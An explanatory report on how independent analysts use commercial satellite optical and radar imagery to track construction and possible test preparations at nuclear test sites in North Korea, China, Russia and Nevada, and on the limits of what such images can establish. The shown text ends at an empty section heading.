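# Commercial satellite imagery of nuclear test sites: what independent analysts can and cannot establish

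## What happens at a nuclear test site, and who watches it from commercial satellites?

A nuclear test site is remote land where a state explodes nuclear devices to learn whether its weapon designs work and what the blasts do to equipment and structures. There have been more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Nearly all came before September 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and no state has announced a test since. The United States, Russia and China still do weapons work at their old test sites and keep programs that would let them resume testing, as Rusten notes in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026).

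Intelligence agencies have photographed nuclear test sites from orbit since the 1960s. For the past quarter century, people without a security clearance have been able to do something similar with commercial satellite images. Researchers at universities, think tanks and newspapers buy or download these images from satellite operators to track tunnels, roads and buildings, particularly at Punggye-ri in North Korea, Lop Nur in China and Novaya Zemlya in Russia.

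Their work now bears on a dispute over nuclear testing. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and in February 2026 a senior US official accused China of a secret test in 2020. Russia and China deny testing. The UN's disarmament chief warned that any resumption of testing could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

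Press reports on satellite images often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a state is building up its test site, that it is preparing a test, and that it has carried one out. Mostly for engineering reasons, a picture of a new tunnel entrance is good evidence for the first claim, weak evidence for the second and almost none for the third.

### Setting up an underground test

Testing went underground because of fallout. In 1954 the American test Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, released 15,000 kilotons, though its designers had expected about 6,000 (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and inhabited islands 100 miles away. Public opposition grew, and in 1963 a treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A second treaty, signed in 1974, capped the two countries' underground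 tests at 150 kilotons. This history comes from *Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a 1989 report by Gregory van der Vink for the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of the US Congress. The report also describes in detail how Americans ran underground tests in Nevada.

Most tests there took place in shafts. For a shaft test, a crew drills a vertical hole, often several feet across, and lowers the device into it with a package of measuring instruments. The lowering can take up to five days. Between 50 and 250 cables, some more than an inch and a half thick, connect the instruments to recording equipment on the surface. The cables have to carry the data out in the instant before the explosion destroys everything at the bottom.

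Then the crew fills the hole with layers of coarse and fine material, setting solid plugs at intervals. Engineers call this stemming. The plugs keep hot gas from shooting up the hole and force it sideways into the rock, where the pores absorb it. Gas can also leak along the cables, so the crew fans them out where they pass through a plug and lets the grout seal around each one.

For a tunnel test, miners dig horizontally into a mountain from an entrance, called the portal or adit, and dump the excavated rock outside as spoil. The device is placed deep inside. Some tunnel tests expose military equipment to the radiation of a nuclear blast, and experimenters must seal the tunnel without wrecking the equipment they want to recover. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of van der Vink's report, describes how the United States did this with three containment vessels nested one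 inside another, with plugs between them. *Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin, 2001), a Soviet counterpart to the American study, shows one large piece of hardware, a pipe about 2 meters in diameter that engineers pumped empty of air for a test in October 1989.

The nuclear device releases its energy within a microsecond, and within tens of milliseconds it has vaporized the rock around it and begun to open a cavity. The shock wave crushes rock as it travels outward, then weakens and continues as seismic waves like those of an earthquake. The cavity stops growing after a few tenths of a second. The surrounding rock then springs back and forms a compressed shell, which closes fractures and holds the gas in. Hours or days later the cavity's roof may fall in, and if the collapse reaches the surface it leaves a crater.

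How deep must the device lie? *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* gives the rule of thumb for Nevada:

depth in feet = 400 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3), with a minimum of 600 feet.

A 150-kiloton test therefore needed about 2,100 feet (640 meters) of rock above it. The 600-foot minimum applied to yields below about 3.4 kilotons, so a 3-kiloton device and a 3-ton device would be buried equally deep. Planners also set the depth by the largest yield the device could conceivably produce, which may be well above the yield they expected. Other countries need not follow American safety rules, and the depth of a tunnel test depends largely on the height of the mountain. Even so, the rule shows why the scale of the digging may be a poor guide to the size of a planned test. Once a tunnel exists, most of the remaining work (placing the device, wiring it and sealing it in) happens under the mountain.

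### What the treaty bans

Article I of the CTBT forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The text does not define a nuclear explosion. It also does not contain the words "zero," "yield" or "threshold," as Dorsey (2010) points out in *The CTBT and Zero Yield*, a briefing from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

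People nonetheless call the CTBT a zero-yield treaty. The phrase refers to chain reactions, since it can't literally mean that no nuclear energy is released. Plutonium constantly gives off heat as it decays, and by Dorsey's figures, 8 kilograms of it releases the energy of a gram of TNT in about five minutes. In a chain reaction, a plutonium nucleus splits and throws out neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Call the average number of new fissions that each fission causes *k*. If *k* is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out, a state physicists call subcritical. One initial fission then leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) fissions, including the first, which makes 10 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, the generations grow and the reaction sustains itself until the material blows apart. A nuclear detonation requires this state, which is called supercritical.

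The United States rules out any test that produces "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind," according to State Department wording quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Subcritical experiments release a little fission energy but are permitted under this standard.

This reading rests on the negotiating record. By Dorsey's account, the United States at first favored a limit of a few pounds of TNT equivalent if the treaty needed a threshold, France and Russia wanted higher limits, and China argued for several hundred tons. In August 1995 President Bill Clinton proposed a limit of zero instead, and the Arms Control Association says the negotiating record shows that Article I adopted this proposal. It also says that all five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and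 France) now understand the ban this way.

The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet critical of the treaty, objected that the treaty offers no definition, so the State Department had to assemble old quotations from diplomats to support its interpretation. According to a National Academies study cited by the Congressional Research Service, Russia and China may also regard some experiments slightly above the line as allowed. This is conjecture about how two governments think, and it contradicts the public understanding. But if it is right, a state could carry out such experiments and believe it was complying, while Washington counted each one as a violation.

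At the lowest level of nuclear experiment, scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives to see how it behaves, while keeping the arrangement subcritical. The United States carried out 34 such experiments between the start of its testing moratorium in 1992 and May 2024, and officials plan to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

Hydronuclear experiments fall just above the line. In them, a chain reaction sustains itself very briefly and releases very little energy. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, draws on a 2012 National Academies report to describe what a state could gain at each level. Hydronuclear experiments are mainly useful for checking that a weapon is safe in an accident and for correcting some computer models. Explosions of up to 100 tons could also help a state develop small fission weapons without boosting, which is the use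 of a little fusion fuel to raise the yield. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a state could work on better designs for implosion weapons, in which explosives crush a core of nuclear material. Full-scale tests are larger, and historically ranged from a few kilotons up to the 150-kiloton cap and, before 1974, far beyond it. "Low-yield test" here means anything from just above the line up to a few hundred tons.

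The United States accuses Russia and China of nuclear testing at different yields. Since 2019 the State Department has said that Russia conducted experiments that produced some nuclear yield, but it has not publicly argued that they were large. It alleges that China conducted one explosion, on 22 June 2020, and prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

### What the monitoring network can settle

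The CTBTO in Vienna, which prepares for the treaty's entry into force, already runs an International Monitoring System (IMS). The system will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 are now certified. Some record seismic waves in the ground, some detect sound in the oceans, some detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gas.

In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said that this network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons and above, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it detected all six North Korean tests. Eleven days later he spoke of *identifying* events of that size, which is more exact because the stations also detect far weaker tremors. The causes of those tremors are hard to determine, since a faint signal may come from a small nuclear explosion, a chemical blast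 or an earthquake.

So the 500-ton figure is a level of confidence for the whole globe, and the network can still detect some smaller explosions. It can do better at a known test site, because seismologists can compare a new signal with recordings of old explosions in the same rock. Liang cites two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another US weapons laboratory, who put the detection limit under these conditions at a few tons or less. A state could raise this limit by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the seismic waves.

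The treaty's monitoring system "was never meant to stand alone," Floyd (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*. A state that suspected a test was meant to be able to ask for clarification and then for an on-site inspection, in which inspectors would look for radioactive gas and disturbed rock. But inspections become available only when the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by all 44 states listed in its annex.

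Nine of the states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force have no ratification in place. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists them: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. Russia had ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is close to universal. The treaty has 188 signatures, and Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region*, 2026). This support does not give inspectors access to Lop Nur, so an accusation about a test of 50 tons can stay open for years. Satellite images are among the few kinds of evidence that outsiders can collect for themselves.

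### The three sites

Punggye-ri lies in the mountains of northeastern North Korea. The country conducted all six of its declared nuclear tests in tunnels there, from October 2006 to September 2017. Of the three sites, only Punggye-ri has had an acknowledged nuclear explosion this century, so analysts can compare their images with tests that everyone agrees happened.

Lop Nur (also spelled Lop Nor) is a desert site in Xinjiang, in northwestern China. China carried out 45 tests there between 1964 and 1996, about half of them in the atmosphere. It conducted the underground tests in horizontal tunnels and vertical shafts, in separate parts of a very large complex. The last acknowledged test took place on 29 July 1996.

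Novaya Zemlya is a Russian archipelago in the Arctic Ocean. The Soviet Union conducted about 130 tests there, including the largest explosion in history, in 1961. The last was an underground test in October 1990. Russia, which inherited the site, has acknowledged none since, but says it conducts subcritical experiments. Most of the personnel live and work in a settlement called Severny. The islands are dark for much of the year and often under cloud, which seriously limits ordinary satellite photography.

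### From one IKONOS image to a small profession

Until the end of the 1990s, the civilian satellite images available to most researchers were too coarse for studying nuclear test sites. The French SPOT satellites, among the best of them, had a resolution of 10 meters, so a tunnel entrance could fit within a single pixel. In September 1999 an American company launched IKONOS, the first commercial satellite with a resolution of about a meter. Analysts could then distinguish a tunnel entrance from the road leading to it and the pile of excavated rock beside it.

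In a December 2002 paper, the seismologist Mark Fisk used the new images to study Lop Nur. Fisk aligned the seismograms of past Chinese tests to work out the explosions' relative positions, then looked for the matching tunnels in an IKONOS image from 2000. The image showed four areas with tunnel entrances, which Fisk labeled A to D. Entrance A had the clearest signs of digging and was probably the newest. C was the most eroded, so Fisk took it for the oldest and linked it to China's first tunnel test in that area, in October 1976. The July 1996 test probably belonged to A or B. For a test in September 1992, Fisk could only call B and D reasonable candidates.

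Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, returned to that image in Arms Control Wonk's *Subcritical Testing at Lop Nor* (2009). He compared it with a 2005 Google Earth image and found a fifth entrance, west of A, to a tunnel dug at Lop Nur after China signed the test ban. Lewis took this as strong evidence of subcritical experiments and connected it with press reports that US intelligence had seen test preparations there in April 2001 but disagreed about their purpose. Several experiments reportedly followed that year. Seismic stations recorded nothing, and American aircraft sampling the air found no gas indicating a chain reaction.

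The argument is reasonable, but the two pictures support only part of it. They show that the tunnel entrance appeared between 2000 and 2005. The idea that the tunnel was used for subcritical experiments comes from the press reports and the lack of seismic detections. Lewis granted that the tunnel might have been dug after the 2001 experiments, in which case it could not have been used for them.

Lewis works at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California. The center has studied test sites in all three countries. Lewis and a colleague, Anne Pellegrino, found existing images scarce and very expensive when they were making an annotated online tour of Novaya Zemlya. According to Gudbergsdottir, writing for Middlebury, they therefore hired Planet Labs, which operates a large fleet of small satellites, to photograph the site regularly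 for a year whenever light and cloud allowed. The center also supplied the images for a September 2023 CNN story about construction at the Russian, Chinese and American sites. A written summary appeared as Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Test Sites Are Too Damn Busy* (2023).

38 North and Beyond Parallel, both based in Washington, publish much of what the public knows about Punggye-ri. 38 North is a website on North Korean affairs run by the Stimson Center, a think tank. Beyond Parallel is a project on Korea at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank. CSIS also runs the Project on Nuclear Issues, which covers nuclear weapons policy more widely.

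Open Nuclear Network, a program of the Austrian organization PAX sapiens, has compared several sites using the same method. *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* (Shin, Richard and colleagues, 2024) covers Punggye-ri, Lop Nur, Novaya Zemlya and the American site in Nevada from July 2023 to March 2024. The analysts found upkeep at all four sites and no sign of an imminent test, but they could not exclude subcritical or very small supercritical experiments. Including Nevada was useful because the United States publishes a fair amount about its work there, and the analysts could check their reading of the images against it.

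AllSource Analysis is a firm that sells interpretation of satellite images. Renny Babiarz, an analyst who has worked there, analyzed the images for a December 2023 *New York Times* report on new drilling at Lop Nur. In Japan, the ROLES research program at the University of Tokyo combines satellite images with expertise on the Russian military. Two organizations in nearby Norway also watch Novaya Zemlya. Bellona is an environmental foundation that has worked for decades on nuclear hazards in the Russian Arctic, and the *Barents Observer* is an online newspaper in Kirkenes, a few miles from the Russian border.

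## How do analysts recognize test preparations in an image?

Analysts mostly compare the image with earlier ones of the same place. A single image may show a tunnel entrance, sheds, trucks and a pile of rock, but not whether the trucks come every week or arrived for the first time yesterday. *Commercial Satellite Imagery and the CTBT Verification Process* (Gupta and Pabian, 1998) describes an early case. In December 1995, India faced public allegations that it was preparing a nuclear test in the Rajasthan desert, and Indian officials denied any nuclear activity there. Gupta and Pabian compared French SPOT images from March 1995 and March 1996. The later image showed new security perimeters, a branching line on the ground and many more vehicle tracks around the crater of India's 1974 test. An Indian satellite photographed the same changes a month later. Gupta and Pabian concluded only that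 the activity was consistent with unconventional weapons testing, which could include nuclear testing. India next tested in that desert in May 1998.

### Working through a set of images

In *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Krawec (2025) divides the work into establishing context, collecting images, analyzing them and drawing conclusions. At a test site, establishing context means forming a baseline of what the site normally looks like. Before ordering images for their study of four test sites, Shin and colleagues used documents and published histories to map each site and list the signs that test preparations might produce.

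Analysts compare images from different dates, using objects that have not moved as reference points. 38 North's *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2017) tracked the spread of a spoil pile relative to a small shack and a shallow rectangular pit nearby. The images should come from similar times of day and days of the week, or an analyst may mistake normal weekend quiet for an evacuation.

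Analysts next list what changed, keeping description separate from interpretation because interpretations can turn out to be wrong. Beyond Parallel first identified a building near Tunnel 3 at Punggye-ri as a probable office for the site's engineers, and later as a shed for vehicles or equipment. 38 North once labeled a scar on the mountainside as a possible pit dug for material to seal a tunnel. It acknowledged in *More Potential Questions About the Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site Destruction* (2018) that journalists' photographs from the ground showed a landslide.

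Then the analyst lists every explanation that fits the changes and asks what else each one predicts. 38 North's *New Tunneling Activity at the North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (2013) had good evidence of digging, because the fresh spoil was light gray, like rock from inside the mountain, while the surface dirt is brown. The article offered three possible purposes for the digging but said it was too early to choose among them. Finally, the analyst gives a level of confidence for each claim, usually with words such as "possible" or "probable," because an analyst can be nearly certain of the digging and have little idea what it is for.

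Shin and colleagues were able to check this method against a known event after the United States set off a chemical explosion in Nevada's P-Tunnel on 18 October 2023 and announced it the same day. Images from the following days showed vehicles and equipment at the tunnel entrance and at a nearby camp. Weeks later, there were fewer vehicles at the entrance and the camp had emptied. The crews had probably been checking the results of the explosion. But vehicles were moving all over the site at the time, and even knowing the date, the analysts could not confidently tell the experiment from upkeep. They attributed this to the lack of a long, continuous baseline. The images they published were all taken after the explosion, so we can learn little from this trial about whether the preparations would have stood out.

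### What the sensors show

In optical satellite images, the size of a pixel on the ground limits what an analyst can make out. At 10 meters per pixel, as in the SPOT images of India, analysts can see new roads and cleared perimeters but not a truck. At 3 meters, a truck is a smudge two or three pixels long, while a new building or a growing spoil pile is clearly visible. At 50 centimeters, analysts can distinguish a truck from a bulldozer and see mine carts on their rails. At 30 centimeters, they can see smaller equipment, and people if the light is good.

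Analysts can easily read too much into a barely visible object. 38 North's *Update on North Korea's Nuclear Test Site* (2016) reported a "small crate or trailer" of about 1.9 by 0.75 meters outside a portal. At 50 centimeters per pixel, it would cover about four pixels by one and a half, which explains why the analysts could not say which it was. The December 2023 *New York Times* article on Lop Nur, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *China quietly rebuilds secretive base for nuclear test*, reports that analysts can discern the tail numbers of aircraft. If a legible digit needs about five pixels of height, it would have to be 1.5 meters tall even at 30 centimeters per pixel.

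Sharper images cost more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Lop Nur covers roughly 100,000 square kilometers, about the size of Virginia, so photographing all of it once would cost at least about $1.5 million. Analysts therefore search with coarser images and buy sharp ones of a few spots. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*, the James Martin Center increasingly uses Planet's 3-meter images, which cover the earth almost daily, and 30-meter images from the American Landsat satellites.

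Searching at this scale takes software, and machine learning could do more of the sorting. But a program would probably struggle to learn to recognize preparations for a nuclear test, because North Korea's six tests are too few examples to train it or to measure how often it would miss a test or raise a false alarm.

How often a site is photographed matters as much as how sharp the images are. NOAA (2023), the US agency that licenses private imaging satellites, found that foreign suppliers could offer 30-centimeter images of a place about once every 24 hours. Clouds spoil many of these opportunities. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records, explains that visible and near-infrared images also need daylight. On Novaya Zemlya, darkness rules out useful images of this kind from about November until February.

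Snow hides old tracks and small equipment, but it also gives analysts a clean surface with a known date. In January 2017, 38 North saw a dark fan of rock on fresh snow at Punggye-ri's North Portal, which meant that someone had dumped the rock after the snowfall. Tire tracks on fresh snow likewise show that vehicles passed after it fell.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud because the satellite sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes. Smooth pavement reflects the pulses away and looks dark, while metal boxes and sharp edges look bright. At Lop Nur, ROLES used SAR to identify spoil piles with crisp edges, a dark yard that was probably paved, and two bright objects about 3 meters across outside a tunnel. It also noted a faint line that might be a cable leading inside. ROLES interpreted these features as signs of a possible return to testing,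 but did not determine whether that would involve explosions or only subcritical experiments. The radar images alone support only the conclusion that crews maintain these tunnels and that heavy vehicles probably use the yard.

Radar is more convincing when it compares two passes along the same track. If nothing has disturbed the ground, the echoes match closely; if a truck has driven over it, they don't. Shin and colleagues used a pair of images from 5 and 14 February 2024, along with tracks in an optical image, to infer that people had returned to a suspected subcritical test site on Novaya Zemlya after the polar night. (A related technique, InSAR, measures movement of the ground itself.)

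Thermal images, which record heat that the ground and buildings give off, are less useful than radar for recognizing test preparations. Landsat's thermal sensor has a resolution of about 100 meters, and a crew laying cables inside a mountain gives off very little heat. Thermal images are helpful where an industrial process runs hot. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Eyes on U* (2019) recommends them for judging whether a uranium mill is operating, and Bermudez, Cha and Jun (2024) studied two years of Landsat thermal images of Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex.

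### Signs of construction and signs of a test

Shin and colleagues published a table of signs for each of the four sites, with other activities that might explain each sign. The table below draws on their lists. Its last column gives a judgment of how much each sign, seen alone, should raise the expectation of a test within weeks. The more often a sign appears when no test follows, the less it should raise that expectation.

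| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing spoil pile | Digging is under way | Tunnel repair, permitted experiments | Low |
| Mine carts and rails | People are working inside | Routine upkeep | Low |
| New portal | A new or reopened tunnel | Storage, permitted experiments | Low |
| Drill rig | A deep vertical hole | Rock sampling, prospecting, waste disposal | Low |
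| New power line | Plans for long-term use | Any permanent facility | Very low |
| Road cleared of snow | Someone needs access in winter | Maintenance, guards | Low |
| Cables into a tunnel | Instruments | Lighting, pumps, ventilation | Low to moderate |
| Instrument trailers | Plans to record an experiment | Chemical explosion, subcritical experiment, training | Moderate |
| Gravel or plugs going into a tunnel | Stemming, to seal in a blast | Rail ballast, tunnel lining, chemical explosion | Moderate to high |
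| Staff and carts pulled out | An explosion is close | Security incident, chemical explosion | High, but short-lived |

The signs of construction, in the upper part of the table, last for months or years, so satellites rarely miss them. 38 North's *Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2018) reported carts, workers and a fast-growing spoil pile at the West Portal throughout December 2017. It was right about the digging, but five months later North Korea blew up the entrance in front of foreign journalists.

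A drill rig reveals more than a tunnel portal because analysts can use the equipment around it to estimate the hole's depth. At Lop Nur, Renny Babiarz noticed a road grader and a front-end loader in empty desert in early 2021 and followed the new road to a rig almost 90 feet tall. From the rig, a stack of drill pipe and a pit of drilling fluid, he estimated that the hole would be at least a third of a mile (more than 500 meters) deep. A former head of drilling in Nevada told the *Times* that the United States never used vertical shafts for subcritical tests because drilling them cost so much. If the hole is a test shaft, a large explosion is therefore the more likely purpose. Shin and colleagues listed several other possible uses, including rock sampling and deep disposal of nuclear waste.

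Digging usually slows before a tunnel is ready for use. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites building materials outside the tunnels as a sign that crews were finishing the interior and doing little new excavation. By the same logic, if a spoil pile at a test site stops growing, work may have stopped or the tunnel may be finished.

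Signs that a test is near, such as cables, are smaller and don't last as long. 38 North's *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2022) describes cabling run into the entrance of Tunnel 3, which North Korea was restoring. There was a shelter next to the entrance for equipment supplying the tunnel with air, light and power. Miners need these too, so analysts could not tell from the cable alone whether workers were digging or wiring the tunnel for a test.

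Stemming material is similarly hard to identify. Piles of what looked like gravel lay near the North Portal on 29 October 2016, and most were gone by 9 November. 38 North's *Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2016) suggested that workers had spread the gravel on the roads, laid it under the rails or taken it into the tunnel. Only gravel taken into the tunnel could have been used for stemming, and the images could not show where the gravel went.

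Several signs together are stronger evidence than any one alone, unless a single ordinary activity could produce them all. In March 2017, 38 North (2017) described vehicles or equipment trailers near a portal, marks on the ground that suggested cables, and water pumped out of the tunnel, presumably to keep instruments dry. It concluded that test preparations were well under way. It also said that the images did not prove that a device was present or show when a test would happen, and the next test did not take place until September.

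The strongest signs would be equipment that has hardly any other use. The lists of signs for Nevada include large steel or concrete plugs and an escorted truck convoy carrying the device. Those for Novaya Zemlya include both the special container that holds the device and a command post with red flags to guide helicopters. A satellite would have to pass at the right moment to catch most of these. The descriptions also come from Cold War practice, and Shin and colleagues warn that procedures have probably changed since then.

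Analysts cannot rely even on seeing a site evacuated before a test. About 40 minutes after North Korea's test of January 2016, a satellite photographed people and vehicles in the site's main support area and a few people at the North Portal. 38 North's *The Challenge of Predicting Future North Korean Nuclear Tests* (2016) reasoned that the North Koreans were confident the mountain would contain the blast.

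### From a spoil pile to a length of tunnel

Spoil is the one sign that analysts can turn into a measurement. Before the two tests of 2016, the pile outside the North Portal measured about 100 by 40 meters, according to 38 North, and was shaped like a teardrop. It therefore covered roughly 3,000 square meters. Suppose that it was 10 meters high at its thickest and, because the sides sloped, half that on average. Broken rock has gaps between the pieces and takes up about 1.5 times as much space as solid rock. For a tunnel 4 meters wide and 4 meters high, the calculation runs:

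volume of the pile = 3,000 m² × 5 m = 15,000 m³

solid rock removed = 15,000 m³ ÷ 1.5 = 10,000 m³

length of tunnel = 10,000 m³ ÷ 16 m² = 625 m

The weakest inputs are the tunnel's cross-section and the height of the pile. The same volume of rock implies a tunnel length of 1,100 meters if the tunnel is 3 meters by 3, but only 400 if it is 5 by 5. The swelling factor affects the estimate less. Using 1.3 instead of 1.5 raises the length from 625 to about 720 meters.

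Analysts can estimate the height from shadows:

height = length of shadow × tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

A spoil pile's height is hard to measure from its shadow. Loose rock settles at a slope of about 35 degrees, so the pile casts a shadow beyond its base only when the sun is below that angle. At Punggye-ri, the midday sun is that low only from about November to mid-February. With the sun at 25 degrees, a 10-meter pile on level ground casts a shadow 21 meters long, measured from the crest. The crest is rounded, so its position is hard to pinpoint, and an error of 2 meters in the shadow's length changes the calculated height by about 1 meter, or 10 percent.

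Sloping ground causes much larger errors, and miners tend to dump spoil down mountainsides. If the ground falls away from the pile at 10 degrees, the shadow stretches to about 34 meters, and an analyst who assumes level ground will estimate the pile's height at 16 meters. If the ground rises at 10 degrees, the shadow shrinks to less than 16 meters and the estimated height is only 7 meters. The estimated tunnel length then ranges from 280 meters, using the low height and a wide tunnel, to almost 1,800 meters, using the high one and a narrow tunnel. Software can remove much of this error by computing heights directly from two images taken at different angles, but the analyst still has to know the shape of the ground under the pile.

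Seismologists located the January 2016 explosion about 2 kilometers from the North Portal, farther than the highest estimate of the tunnel's length. The pile may have been thicker than assumed, or the miners may have dumped rock elsewhere or extended an older tunnel. The tunnel may also have been narrow, since 10,000 cubic meters of rock would be enough for 2 kilometers if it were only 2.2 meters square. So the method gives only an order of magnitude. It is more reliable for comparing the same pile on two dates, because much of the error is the same both times.

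Analysts of other underground sites face the same difficulty. Experts used spoil piles and other satellite data to estimate that the tunnels Iran was building near Natanz were 260 to 328 feet deep, but the Institute for Science and International Security thought they might go deeper (Los Angeles Times, *Iranian nuclear site being built deep underground poses a new challenge*, 2023).

Spoil can also disappear. In July 2013 a flood washed away most of the pile at Punggye-ri's South Portal. In May 2022 workers there spread gray rock from the tunnel on the access roads, probably to strengthen them, and 38 North warned that its estimates of tunnel length would become less precise. At NNSS, the American test site in Nevada, researchers have explored inferring a tunnel's dimensions from how the ground above it sinks, without relying on spoil.

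### Hiding the work

The simplest way to hide something from an optical satellite is to put a roof over it. Pictures in Arms Control Wonk's *New Construction at Yondoktong* show that by February 2021 a new structure blocked the view of two tunnel entrances at Yongdoktong, a site where North Korea may store nuclear weapons. At Lop Nur, Babiarz found a second drill site deeper in the hills, with the rig's support equipment carefully covered. But analysts can see when a roof or net appears, and so know where to look.

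Preparations are harder to detect when crews time their work around satellite passes. Most commercial optical satellites pass between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. local time, and anyone can look up their orbits. A crew can keep its trucks under cover during those hours and work in the evening. It can also dump spoil in a disused tunnel, where satellites can't see it. Radar satellites make night work riskier, but their images show less detail and someone has to order them.

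Gupta and Pabian expected states to prefer disguise to full concealment. An ordinary military base already has guards and roads, and it provides a ready explanation for traffic to a test shaft. The old test sites also offer this cover because they all host permitted work that uses the same tunnels and trucks.

North Korea's test preparations seem to have become harder to see in satellite images. Two to three months before its February 2013 test, images showed tracks on the ground, a satellite dish at the North Portal and more people than usual. Before the January 2016 test, they showed a patch of disturbed rock about three weeks ahead and a single vehicle the day before. 38 North's *High Resolution Satellite Imagery Shows Continued Tunnel Construction at Punggye-ri* (2015) reported the disturbed rock but left open whether it was from maintenance. After the test, 38 North (2016) had no doubt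 that North Korea was deliberately making the site harder to interpret, and gave deception as one possible reason. That is plausible, but a practiced crew working in a tunnel it had already equipped would also leave fewer traces.

Concealment makes a finding of "no change" weaker evidence that no test is coming. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a test in the coming month at 10 percent, and that any preparations would show up in images nine times out of ten. If the images show no preparations, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If the state hides its work well enough that preparations would show up only three times in ten, the same images lower the chance only to about 7 percent.

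Careful analysts acknowledge that satellite images may show little sign of an upcoming test. A month after the January 2016 test, 38 North's *Is North Korea Preparing for a Fifth Nuclear Test?* (2016) reported few if any signs of preparation but added that another test could come with little or no warning. In 2024, Shin and colleagues warned that Tunnel 3 looked ready from outside and that North Korea might need to do very little more that a satellite could see.

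## Can satellites detect an underground explosion after it has happened?

Even if a state hides its preparations well, analysts may still find a trace of the explosion. An underground test moves the ground above it, and radar satellites have measured this movement in Nevada, at Lop Nur and at Punggye-ri. But the smallest North Korean test in the published radar studies had a yield of more than 10 kilotons, while the United States says China has prepared for much smaller tests, with yields of hundreds of tons.

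### How the ground moves

The blast first pushes the surface up and outward. Some of this movement is permanent, because the explosion makes its cavity by forcing rock outward. Other processes then lower the surface. The shock wave throws up layers of rock near the surface, which fall back, and the crushed rock around the cavity settles. If the cavity's roof falls in, the collapse can spread upward and leave a column of rubble called a chimney. On a mountain, the shaking can also set off landslides.

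38 North's *What a "Chimney Collapse" Means (and Doesn't Mean) for Mt. Mantap* (2018) explained that the chimney collapse at Punggye-ri was under hundreds of meters of granite and did not imply that cracks had opened to the surface. Several news outlets that year had wrongly taken the phrase to mean that the whole site had caved in or was leaking radiation.

### Measuring movement with radar

A radar satellite records the strength of each echo and also its phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. In InSAR, software compares the phases in two images taken from nearly the same position, days or weeks apart. If a patch of ground has moved toward the satellite in the meantime, the echo has less distance to travel and its phase shifts. The pulse covers the distance twice, out and back, so half a wavelength of movement shifts the echo by a full cycle:

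movement along the line of sight = (wavelength ÷ 2) × phase change in cycles

The software draws the result as a map of colored bands called fringes, each representing one full cycle. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites use C-band radar, with a wavelength of about 5.6 centimeters, so one fringe equals 2.8 centimeters of movement. Japan's ALOS-2 uses L-band radar, at about 24 centimeters, so one fringe equals 12 centimeters.

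C-band should therefore be more sensitive, but on a wooded mountain it often gives no usable result. The method requires the small objects that reflect the pulse to stay in place between passes. C-band waves reflect off leaves and twigs, which wind and growth rearrange. The phase then varies at random from pixel to pixel, which specialists call decorrelation. L-band waves mostly pass through the leaves and reflect off trunks and the ground.

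Steep slopes cause other errors. The radar beam points sideways, so a slope that faces the satellite shrinks to a few pixels, and the far side of a ridge may lie in shadow. The satellite also never returns to exactly the same position, so hills look slightly different on each pass. Software removes this effect using a height map, but errors in the map show up as false ground movement. *Satellite radar observation of large surface collapses* (Baek, Jung and Kim, 2020) used two pairs of images of Punggye-ri, one taken from positions about 64 meters apart and the other from positions about 11 meters apart. The first pair was about six times as sensitive to the terrain.

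Moist air also slows the signal. The delay changes from day to day and, in mountains, can change with altitude, which can look like a few centimeters of movement. Landslide researchers face the same problem, and *Applications and Advancements of Spaceborne InSAR in Landslide Monitoring and Susceptibility Mapping* (Fang, 2025) lists corrections for it among the past decade's main advances.

### Nevada and Lop Nur

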